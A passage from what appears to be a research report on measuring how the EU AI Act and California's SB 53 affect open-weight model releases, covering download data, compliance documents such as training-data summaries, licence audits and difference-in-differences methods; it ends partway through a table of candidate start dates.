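Longpre and colleagues worked with Hugging Face staff and had access to internal records. They released weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 for 851,000 models, counting each user at most once a day for each model. This is the cleanest long series, but it covers only models that were still public when the team collected the data. It also ends in the month when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began, so it contains almost no data from after that point. The team's online dashboard is more current but uses the less precise public counts.

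To remove automatic traffic, much of the analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This is sensible for tracking trends but could be badly misleading for evaluating a rule. If a law ended new releases and everyone kept using old models, the filtered count would fall to zero within a year while actual use stayed the same.

Secondary accounts of the data also need checking. Hugging Face's spring review attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. The original study attributes that share to 2,875 models, drawn from the top 200 in each of 265 weeks.

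Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 leading language models from November 2023. Hugging Face gave them the early figures for six large developers, and since July 2025 they have recorded the public totals every day. They removed unusual spikes from the data up to 10 July 2025 but not from the data they added from August onwards. An event study of 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's model duties began, would therefore mix the effect of this change in method with any effect of the law.

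The choice of which models to count matters at least as much as the errors in counting. Estimates of China's share of downloads differ widely:

| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of all types created between August 2024 and August 2025 | 17% |
| Hugging Face's spring review | Downloads over roughly the year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models, all downloads from November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |

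Growth in Chinese models explains some of the gap. But Longpre and colleagues also attributed 58% of downloads to individuals and online groups, some of whom repackage Chinese models, while Lambert and Brand count mostly models from companies with a known headquarters. A researcher could find a large or a small "Chinese response" to a European rule depending on which list they used, so they should choose the list before looking at the outcome.

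Downloads also depend on a model's age. According to Hugging Face's spring review, interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release, and engagement lasts about six weeks on average. Downloads of a model released in July 2026 would probably have fallen in August whether or not the Commission had gained the power to impose fines.

### Derivatives, routed requests and scans

Derivative models are evidence that people adapted a model rather than only downloading it. Researchers find them through the tag in which a developer names the parent model, so they miss untagged adaptations and any that companies keep private. Counts also depend on which models are included. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. By 1 December, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026)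 reported more than 170,000, citing the platform's autumn review. That is about 50% more than the lower March count but less than the higher one.

Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and those that only convert a model to another file format. Some spam remained and caused a spike in June 2024.

OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests on to models hosted by many companies. It counts the tokens processed, which is a much closer measure of use than downloads. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models' share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. However, OpenRouter gave them data on only the ten most used open models for each month, so when their chart shows Meta falling from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, the zero means only that no Meta model made the top ten. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter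 because its customers and selection of models are limited, and because it overstates the use of models that people cannot easily reach through another service. Its data also exclude any use of models on people's own hardware.

Internet scans can find a little of that local use. Many people run models with a free program called Ollama, and some leave it open to the internet by mistake. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 machines exposed this way in 130 countries. Repeated scans could show whether people keep running a model after its developer withdraws it, which download counts cannot show. But scans find only exposed machines, so they miss offline laptops, well-protected company servers and, presumably, the machines of careful criminals.

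### What Congress could find out

The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report of 20 November 2026 shows that even a government can struggle to track the use of open-weight models. Its first finding is that many American companies already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is "hard to track". Over seven months, the two committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. They also held roundtables with industry and federal agencies and received classified briefings. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

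These cases are good evidence of how large companies adopt open weights, and internal records like these are better than anything a scraper can collect. But estimating what share of American companies does the same would take a random sample of firms. Many of those firms might not know whether they use open weights, because the model may be inside software they bought from someone else.

One of the report's twelve recommendations is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. If suppliers had to keep such lists, researchers could for the first time follow a model from its publication to the companies that depend on it. But the lists would not cover use before the requirement took effect, so they would provide no baseline for comparison. Companies might also drop Chinese models to avoid disclosing them, and the requirement would then change the use that researchers were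 trying to measure.

### Records that the laws create

The AI Act and SB 53 oblige developers to produce records that nobody could scrape. The public can read only some of them.

| Record | Who holds it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold | European Commission | No, but the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models |
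| Technical documentation under the AI Act | The developer, for the authorities on request | No |
| Training-data summary | The developer | Yes |
| Signatories of the EU's code of practice | European Commission | Yes |
| SB 53 release reports and risk frameworks | The developer | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53 incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | No, but the office must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

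There is no official list of models covered by the open-source exemption, because developers do not apply for it or tell anyone that they are relying on it. Such a list would be the most useful record for studying the exemption. Without it, researchers have to work out each model's status from its licence, price, documentation and estimated compute, and they will sometimes disagree with the developer or with the Commission.

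The code of practice is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they meet the Act's duties. Its list of signatories names companies, not models. When the Commission published the first list in August 2025, Meta had refused to sign and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signature is a promise, so researchers can use the list to group companies but not to measure compliance. The companies that signed were probably the ones most willing to comply anyway.

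SB 53's incident reports are a limited source for studying harm from open models. The duty to report began only in January 2026, so there are no earlier reports for comparison, and a rising number could reflect better reporting. Anonymised totals may also make it impossible to separate open models from closed ones. Few open-weight models are likely to exceed the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's first full evaluation of the law is not due until August 2029, three years after it gains the power to fine model providers. The AI Office could make that evaluation far better by keeping dated records now of which models it has asked about and what their developers changed in response, even if it publishes them only later.

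### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

Most of these data come from Hugging Face, a platform that NVIDIA has agreed to buy for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), who runs the chip company, announced the deal on 3 September 2026 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and would not require NVIDIA hardware. These promises protect the people who publish and use models, but they do not commit NVIDIA to keeping the interface free for researchers, explaining changes to the counting rules or sharing internal logs.

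Access to those logs already depends on goodwill. Longpre and colleagues had co-authors at Hugging Face, and Lambert and Brand got their early figures from its staff. NVIDIA is also a large publisher of open models, with more than 200 new repositories in the first seven months of 2026 according to 华尔街见闻, so it would run the counter used to rank its own models against its rivals'. An innocent change, such as a stricter limit on requests or a new way of filtering bots, is more likely to distort the figures than deliberate manipulation, which nothing suggests NVIDIA plans. Such a change would come in the first months of European enforcement and could be mistaken for an effect of the law. Independent daily copies of the public data, like the one Lambert and Brand have kept since July 2025, would help researchers spot the change if someone is still making them when it happens.

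## Looking for compliance in repositories and published documents

Release catalogues and download counts show what developers publish, but a developer can publish a popular model and ignore every duty attached to it. To look for compliance, researchers have to read what developers write, including the model cards and comments on Hugging Face, the licences, and the documents that the AI Act requires.

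### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

In November 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues published the first systematic search of Hugging Face for mentions of the Act. They collected public repositories of models, datasets and "Spaces" (applications that run on the platform) created up to 2 September 2026. They chose that date, a month after fines became possible, to give developers time to react. From these repositories they took about 4.2 million cards, one million user discussions and more than 70 million commit messages, which are the notes that developers attach to their edits.

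The search terms were "AI Act", "Artificial Intelligence Act", "AIA" and the law's official number, 2024/1689. The search returned 3,332 records, and two people independently sorted them all into categories. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the records were discarded as irrelevant or not in English. Most of the false matches came from "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

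That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commit messages. The cards make up 0.033% of all cards, or about one in 3,000.

About 81% of these cards contain a statement of compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners claim that their model complies. Others tell users in the EU that they are responsible for following the law themselves. Few owners explain how they comply. Another 137 cards describe resources about the Act, such as a chatbot that answers questions on it, and more than a hundred describe tools for checking compliance. The commit messages are similar, with 63 about compliance statements and the rest about tools and explanatory material.

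In nine cards, the owners say that the Act doesn't apply to them. One argues that its model is not general-purpose because it falls below the Act's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. That threshold comes from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act, and the Commission says that a smaller model can still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. The owner may well be right that the model is not general-purpose, but misread the law in reaching that conclusion.

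Discussions contain more accusations, with fifteen of the 41 alleging a violation. A single user opened ten of the fifteen, so they are weak evidence that Hugging Face's users are policing one another. In three of those ten, other people reported the user for spam, and in two the repository's owners hid the discussion. Four of the other five concern licences or copyright.

The most informative record is a developer's explanation for withdrawing Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators. The developer wrote that it wanted to consolidate its models and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026". This is direct evidence that the law contributed to a withdrawal, which counting mentions of the law could not provide. But it is only one developer's account, and the developer might have withdrawn the models anyway as part of the consolidation. The 2026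 date also fits the Act's rules on marking AI-generated images better than its duties on general-purpose models, which older models need not meet until August 2027.

### Why 0.033% is not a compliance rate

Most of the 4.2 million cards belong to repositories that currently have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models. More than half of the cards describe datasets or Spaces, and most of the models either fall outside those rules or are old enough that their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

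If 500 models required a training-data summary in September 2026, and every developer published an excellent one and mentioned the Act in the model's card, those cards would make up 0.012% of the total. Perfect compliance would therefore produce a lower figure than the one Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found.

The number of mentions is also a poor measure of how many developers comply. Anyone can write "compliant with the EU AI Act" in a model card. A developer can also meet every duty without naming the law, for instance by publishing a training-data summary on its own website and keeping its technical documentation ready for the authorities. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say that a mention doesn't demonstrate compliance and that the lack of one doesn't imply a breach. Yet they conclude that the gap between published repositories and documented compliance "requires immediate action". Their data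 can't support that conclusion, because they don't know how many of the repositories have anything to document.

Their results also come from a single snapshot, so they don't show whether mentions became more common when the duties began or when fines became possible. Hugging Face keeps the edit history of each card. With a modest amount of work, a researcher could use the histories of the 1,394 cards to find out when each owner added the statement.

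### A better denominator

A compliance rate needs a list of the models that owe a particular duty on a particular date. For the training-data summary, a researcher could build the list like this:

1. Take the models that developers first offered in the EU on or after 2 August 2025.
2. Keep those that generate language, images or video and whose estimated training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Flag the borderline cases, since the Commission treats that figure only as an indication.
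3. Remove copies, format conversions and adaptations that used less than a third of the original model's compute.
4. Group the versions of a model that a single summary can cover.
5. Search for each summary on the developer's own website as well as on every page where it distributes the model.

The rate is then the number of models with a summary divided by the number on the list. The list would contain perhaps hundreds of models instead of millions, so people could check each one by hand.

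The rate is also worth calculating with each model weighted by its downloads, because documentation varies greatly with popularity. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier study of datasets on Hugging Face in which 86% of the 100 most downloaded had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. If the same is true of models, most users could be getting well-documented models even if most developers ignore the rules.

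### Who qualifies for the exemption

To study the open-source exemption, a researcher also has to divide the list into exempt and non-exempt models. Each condition needs its own check.

| Condition | What to check | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not pose systemic risk | Estimated training compute and any decision by the Commission | Estimates close to 10^25 FLOP |
| The licence is free and open-source | The full text of the licence and of any parent model's licence | The licence tag on Hugging Face |
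| The developer does not charge for the model | Prices, and what users must hand over to get the files | A free download that requires personal data |
| Weights, architecture and usage information are public | The model card and technical report | A card that exists but is nearly empty |

Licence labels are especially weak evidence of compliance. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three standard permissive licences. They used software that compares files with a library of known licences, and counted a licence as present if at least 90% of its text was there. The repositories of 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. The sample included only models with a traceable training dataset and at least one application on GitHub, so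 these were not abandoned experiments. Of the GitHub applications they checked, 74.2% had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

To qualify for the exemption, the Act requires a developer to release the model "under a free and open-source licence", and it is unclear whether a label naming such a licence is enough. All 4,077 models meet the licence condition if a label is enough, but 95.8% fail it if the repository must contain the licence text. An audit should report both figures until a court or the Commission settles the question.

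Where the licence text exists, the auditor has to read it for disqualifying terms. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* notes that Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids using the model to improve competing models, in addition to its clause about very large companies. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions, but a ban on improving competing models has no obvious safety purpose.

A model that costs no money can also fail the condition on charging. The Commission considers a developer to be charging for a model if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless it uses the data strictly for security. Many gated models on Hugging Face require a name and an email address, so whether they are exempt may depend on how the developer uses that data, which outsiders can't see. A sensible approach is to label these models "unclear" and check whether the results change when they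 are counted as exempt instead of non-exempt.

Openness indexes can provide some of the evidence. The European Open Source AI Index rates each component of a model separately and treats openness as a matter of degree. It places Llama near the closed end of its scale, with little open except the weights, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, near the open end. The index's data are public on GitHub, including older versions, so a researcher can also see what a developer opened or closed after a given date.

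The index is stricter than the Act about training data, however. When Mistral released its Mistral 3 models in December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the index, accused it of "open-washing" for publishing the weights but keeping the training data private. The exemption doesn't require developers to publish their training data, so a model can fail Liesenfeld's test and still qualify. Conversely, a model with fully public data would lose the exemption if its licence allowed only research. The choice of models also matters, because a model can be included because its developer calls it open. Lumo, an assistant from the company Proton, was included for this reason, although the index found nothing open about it.

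Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), written just after negotiators agreed on the Act, warned that open models could end up with worse documentation than closed ones, and that developers would adopt open licences to avoid paperwork while violating the spirit of those licences. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) lists open-washing among the ways to sidestep the Act and blames the lack of a definition of "free and open source". The Commission's guidelines have since partly filled that gap. To show that developers use the exemption to avoid paperwork, a researcher would need examples of companies that changed a licence and then stopped producing documentation. A restrictive licence on a model advertised as open source shows only that the advertising is wrong, and would normally disqualify the developer from the exemption.

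### What model cards and dataset cards contain

The exemption's last condition, public information on architecture and use, is the easiest to meet. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), developers can often satisfy it with a model card. Audits of model cards can therefore help show who qualifies, provided that they check for the information the condition requires.

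In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 model cards on Hugging Face and rated each of 11 topics as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power needed to run or train it. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs.

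Mamirov and colleagues took their legal baseline from Annex IV of the Act, which sets out documentation for high-risk AI systems. Annexes XI and XII cover general-purpose models instead, and exempt developers don't have to follow them, so a card without a safety evaluation isn't evidence of a breach. The results on limitations are more relevant, because an exempt developer must publish information about what its model can't do. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few described them in any depth.

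This work is also hard to automate. The cards contained 947 different section names, and information on how to use the model appeared under 97 of them. A program that looked for a section called "Usage" would wrongly record this information as missing from many cards.

Mamirov and colleagues used a different kind of automation on a separate set of 50 models. Three language models read each model's public documentation and voted on whether it covered a given topic. This cost less than $3 in total, so a researcher could repeat the audit every week, which would be far more useful than a single large audit. Some leading developers scored about 80%, while most companies scored below 60%. But the scores partly reflect the chosen weights, which give 45% of the total to safety evaluations and critical risks and 15% to training data. Before using the scores to detect an effect of the law, the researcher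 should choose weights that match the legal duties and compare the language models' votes with those of human coders.

Datasets have even thinner documentation. In *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, Kapitsaki (2026) analysed the cards of 11,682 datasets with at least 500 downloads each. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report from her results that 3.47% of the cards describe the source data and 6.81% have a section on bias and limitations. Kapitsaki's main interest was privacy law, and people who only publish datasets don't owe a training-data summary. But developers depend on these cards. A developer that trains on a poorly described dataset can name it in a summary but may be unable to tell a copyright holder what it contains.

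### Why the training-data summary is the best public measure

The training-data summary is the only document that the Act requires both exempt and non-exempt developers to publish. Both also need a copyright policy, but they don't have to publish it.

The summary also follows a fixed template. The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. Developers must identify themselves and the model, and describe their public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. A final part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* explains that a developer must post the summary on its official website and on all of the model's public distribution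 channels by the time the model goes on the EU market, so researchers know where to look for it and when it should be there.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into 242 checks, with separate items for details such as the provider's name and contact details. An evaluator scores each item 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by the item's importance. Averaging the results gives a transparency score, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

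Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then used the European Open Source AI Index to identify other developers. As of 12 January they had five documents.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
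| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The scores measure how well a developer completed the template, not how much it revealed. Bria AI's score is high partly because it had less to disclose. It trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template asks relatively little, and the average excludes questions that don't apply. The evaluators also could not check most claims against the training data. One evaluator scored each summary and the other reviewed the scores, so their lack of disagreement is weaker evidence of reliable scoring than the independent coding in the Hugging Face study.

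The legal dates matter in judging Microsoft's document on Phi-4. Microsoft followed the template loosely, left out whole sections and answered one question about data by saying that it follows all relevant laws. But it never labelled the document as a summary under the Act, and because it released Phi-4 in December 2024, it has until August 2027 to publish a proper one. Hugging Face was also early, since it released SmolLM3 in July 2025. Phi-4's document may deserve a poor grade, but it would be wrong to count that as a violation.

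ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reports that the four developers with labelled summaries all had small or open-source models. The search may have exaggerated this pattern, because the researchers used an index of open models to find them, but other evidence suggests it was real. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral 3, all released after the duty began. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data. The following March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, still found none from the leading developers. Some small developers therefore complied without the threat of a fine, while the best-resourced companies did not comply for at least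 the first seven months.

### Counts since fines became possible

The team that ran the 242 checks has kept counting public summaries. On 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) described a very different situation from January's. By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had twice as many summaries.

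| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Found as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | – |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share barely moved. Anyone who counted only the documents would see rapid progress.

Neither percentage is a reliable compliance rate. Twelve of the 80 summaries in December are for older Microsoft models, including Phi-1 and Phi-2, which don't need one until August 2027. Without them the share falls to about 60%. The list of missing summaries includes no Chinese developers. Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are also absent from the summaries found, although both are among the most important publishers of open weights. Adding their recent models would probably lower the rate further. But the lab now counts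 closely related models separately, which lengthens the list of missing summaries. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol as missing even though OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the two might legally be able to share one.

The lists do show that qualifying for the exemption doesn't predict whether a developer publishes a summary. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. If the model meets the other conditions, OpenAI is exempt from the documentation duties but must still publish a summary, and the lab couldn't find one. Summaries for open-weight models also get both high and low grades. Those from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France have some of the best, while DeepSeek-V4's gets D+ on both scales and Phi-4's gets a D and an F. Most summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score around C for transparency and between C and D+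 for usefulness.

Copyright holders can learn very little from many of these documents. In August, the lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used. No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them. Google covered whole families of models with one document. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

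### What the law caused

Several companies published summaries late, which is the clearest sign of a response. Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 were already on the market in December 2025 without meaningful summaries, and the lab's list now includes graded summaries for models in both families. Google and OpenAI had none in March 2026, but the lab had found summaries from both by 7 August. The only Chinese developer it had found a summary from by then was MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

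The timing is consistent with companies responding to the threat of fines, but other things happened in the same months. Journalists reported on the missing summaries in January and March, and the lab named the companies. The AI Office was also talking to developers in private. It sent its formal requests on 24 August and, as Mätzler notes, opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. With only one count on 7 August and another in December, nobody can separate the effect of the threat of fines from the effect of the formal requests.

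The lab may also have become better at searching. Its counts use the date the researchers found a summary, which may be months after the developer posted it. Publication dates would solve this problem, and researchers could get many of them from archived web pages or Hugging Face edit histories. They could then calculate a useful figure, the delay between a model's release and its summary. If that delay shrank for models released after August 2026, developers would be changing their routine rather than clearing a backlog.

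Auditors can also influence what they measure. Blankvoort and colleagues offered to discuss their findings with the four developers that had labelled their summaries, and the Apertus team promised to take the comments into account. Even so, the transparency grade fell from an A to a B+ with the summary for Apertus v1.5. But a developer that knows the 242 checks can write its summary to satisfy them, which could raise its score without telling copyright holders anything more.

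The same problem is harder to solve in audits of model cards, because developers were writing cards long before the Act. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a card. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found one for 66.4% of models in September 2026. The increase may not be due to the law, because the later study counted any card file, even an empty one, and the mix of models on the platform had changed completely in between. Software that creates cards automatically could account for much of the rise.

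The Act almost certainly caused developers to publish these summaries, since hardly anyone would fill in the Commission's template without it, but it may not have led them to disclose more. The Swiss AI Initiative had built Apertus around open data, so its summary may largely repeat what was already public, while OpenAI and Google had published a few lines about their data in their model cards. To measure how much information a summary added, a researcher could apply the 242 checks to everything the developer had made public about the model before the summary appeared, then repeat them with the summary included and compare the results.

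## Comparing regulated and unregulated developers over time

Weight releases are harder to attribute to the AI Act than training-data summaries are. Developers published weights long before the Act, and the number of releases changes every year for commercial and technical reasons. Researchers usually separate a rule's effect from such changes with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the regulated group's.

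### Difference-in-differences

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the simplest version of this method, with two groups and two periods. Call the developers that the rule covers "exposed" (D = 1) and the rest "others" (D = 0). Y₁ and Y₂ are a developer's releases before and after the rule begins, and Y₂(0) is the number it would have released in the second period without the rule. The average effect on exposed developers is:

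τ = E[Y₂ − Y₂(0) | D = 1]

E[… | D = 1] means the average over exposed developers. Difference-in-differences estimates the missing Y₂(0) from the change in the other group:

τ = E[Y₂ − Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₂ − Y₁ | D = 0]

This gives the true effect only under three assumptions:

- Without the rule, average releases would have changed by the same amount in both groups (parallel trends).
- Exposed developers did not change their behaviour before the rule began (no anticipation).
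- The rule did not affect the other developers (no spillover).

The parallel trends assumption allows the groups to start at different levels. It can hold even if European developers publish far fewer models than American ones, as long as the two numbers would have risen or fallen together without the rule.

In an invented example, ten developers are exposed to a rule and ten are not. Releases fall from 40 to 30 in the exposed group and from 50 to 45 in the other. The estimated effect in counts is −10 − (−5) = −5 releases. In proportional terms, releases fall to 75% of their earlier level in the exposed group and to 90% in the other. Since 0.75/0.90 is about 0.83, the estimated effect is a reduction of about 17%. The two estimates differ because the first assumes that the exposed group would have published 35 models without the rule, and the second assumes 36.

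The difference between comparing counts and comparing growth rates is small here, but in a fast-growing field it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose European developers go from 10 releases to 14 while everyone else goes from 100 to 130. If we compare counts, the law appears to have reduced European releases by 26, which assumes that they would otherwise have quadrupled to 40. If we compare growth rates, European releases grew by 40% and the others by 30%, so the law appears to have increased European releases by about 8%.

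*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that parallel trends holds on every scale only if exposure to the rule is as good as random, the distribution of outcomes without the rule is stable over time, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. None of these conditions describes AI developers, so a researcher has to justify the choice of scale. For model releases, a proportional scale is usually more believable than an absolute one.

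Spillover can hide an effect completely. Suppose that without the law, regulated developers would have stayed at 40 releases and unregulated developers at 50, but the law leads both groups to cut releases by 10%, to 36 and 45. The proportional estimate is 0.90/0.90 = 1, or no effect, although the law prevented nine releases. The estimate in counts is −4 − (−5) = +1, as if the law had added a release.

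### Following the difference period by period

With data for many periods, researchers can see when the groups diverge. The usual tool is an event-study regression, which Habibi uses to study the release of Meta's LLaMA model:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βₜDᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is developer i's usual level of releases, φₜ is whatever affects all developers in period t, and εᵢₜ is random variation. The researcher sets βₜ to zero in a baseline period, normally the one just before the event. Every other βₜ is then a difference-in-differences between that period and the baseline. If βₜ is close to zero in the periods before the event, the two groups were moving together.

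Developers can distort the baseline by acting in anticipation of a rule. In another invented example, a rule permanently reduces exposed developers' releases by one per quarter, and those developers also bring three releases forward into the last quarter before the rule begins.

| Quarter | Exposed | Others | β, baseline quarter −1 | β, baseline quarter −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10 | 10 | −3 | 0 |
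| −2 | 10 | 10 | −3 | 0 |
| −1 | 13 | 10 | 0 | +3 |
| 0 (rule begins) | 6 | 10 | −7 | −4 |
| +1 | 9 | 10 | −4 | −1 |

Even after the rush has passed, the rule still seems to reduce releases by four a quarter if the researcher uses the usual baseline. The correct figure is one, which the researcher gets by using the earlier baseline.

With real data, a researcher would not know whether the extra three releases were a rush or whether exposed developers were already growing faster. As *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains, differences before an event can reflect anticipation, different trends or both. In the paper's method, the researcher states how much anticipation is plausible, then calculates how far the trends must have differed to produce the observed data. This yields a range of possible effects. If the researcher is confident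 that some anticipation occurred, the range can be narrower than one that allows only for different trends.

Similar trends before the event are only weak evidence that the groups are comparable, because tests for differences often miss them when data are scarce. Roth and colleagues also warn that proceeding only when such a test finds nothing can distort the results. They suggest instead assuming that the groups could drift apart after the event by as much as they did before it, and checking whether the result still holds. If exposed and other developers had differed by up to three releases a quarter before the event for unrelated reasons, a later gap of one would not be evidence of an effect.

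A researcher also has to decide what the "event" is. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) points out that the no-anticipation assumption is trivial if taken literally, because the future can't affect the past. Researchers normally mean that the decision to adopt a policy had no effect before the policy applied. This is hard to believe of a law that developers could read a year before its duties began. A study that starts in August 2025 can therefore measure only what changed when the duties applied, beyond any changes developers had already made.

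### Who could serve as the comparison group

*Beyond Code* (2025) studies Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT by comparing Italian software developers with French or Portuguese ones. Researchers studying the AI Act have no comparison group as obvious as this.

Comparing European with non-European developers can show only whether Europeans respond more strongly to the Act, because both groups have the same duties if they publish weights for the whole world. Europeans might respond more strongly, since *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that smaller European companies tend to put legal certainty ahead of experimentation. Even if the comparison found no difference, the Act could still have had a large effect on both groups.

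Developers may also follow European rules where they don't have to. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still use the vocabulary of GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose influence has spread well beyond Europe. The AI Act had little visible effect on the policies, and only Mistral mentioned it. This is mild evidence against the Act having a large effect outside Europe, but its requirements for AI models don't oblige companies to change their privacy policies.

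Some developers try to keep their models out of Europe through their licences. Tencent's (2025) licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0, for example, states that it does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. These developers would make a poor comparison group because they chose to exclude Europe, possibly in response to the EU's AI Act. It would be better to treat the exclusion as an outcome and track the share of new models whose licences allow use in the EU. The Act can't fully explain Tencent's terms, though, since the UK has no equivalent law.

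Researchers could instead compare exempt with non-exempt models. Exempt developers still have some duties, so this comparison would measure only the effect of the additional duties on non-exempt developers, not of the whole Act. The estimate would also be biased if developers changed their licences to qualify for the exemption. Suppose there are 20 exempt and 20 non-exempt releases each year, and a developer then moves five of its models to an open licence. Exempt releases rise to 25 and non-exempt releases fall to 15, so the estimated effect is −5 − 5 = −10 releases, although the total is still 40. Researchers can avoid this by grouping developers by the licences they used before the rules were clear and keeping those groups fixed. A company that started later has no earlier licence, so the study would have to leave it out.

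General-purpose and narrow models are more clearly separate in law. As Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* notes, the Act directly regulates only general-purpose models, so a model that just recognises speech does not have the duties that apply to them. Both kinds are also hosted on Hugging Face, so a change in how it counts downloads might affect both in the same way. But demand for them is very different, so there is little reason to expect parallel trends during a boom in language models. A laboratory that cancels a general-purpose model because of the Act may also move its staff to narrow ones. The narrow group would then grow as the regulated group shrank, which would exaggerate the Act's measured effect.

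A triple difference combines two of these comparisons. It subtracts the change in European narrow releases from the change in European general-purpose releases, then subtracts the same difference for developers elsewhere. This removes anything that affects all European developers equally and anything that affects all general-purpose models equally. It would also remove the Act's effect if the Act reduced general-purpose releases by the same proportion everywhere.

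Narrow models are the least bad comparison group for estimating the Act's total effect on releases because the duties don't cover them, but only if the researcher allows for large differences in trend. Comparison with the exempt group is more useful for studying documentation, where it isolates the effect of the duties that the exemption removes.

### Which date, and what else happened

The AI Act also has several plausible starting dates.

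| Event | Problem with the "before" period | Other changes around or after the date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021, Commission proposes the Act | Reliable creation dates on Hugging Face begin in March 2022 | ChatGPT and the boom in language models |
| December 2023, negotiators agree on the Act | Developers had followed the negotiations for more than two years | Rapid growth in Chinese open releases |
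| August 2024, the Act enters into force | The text was already public | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family |
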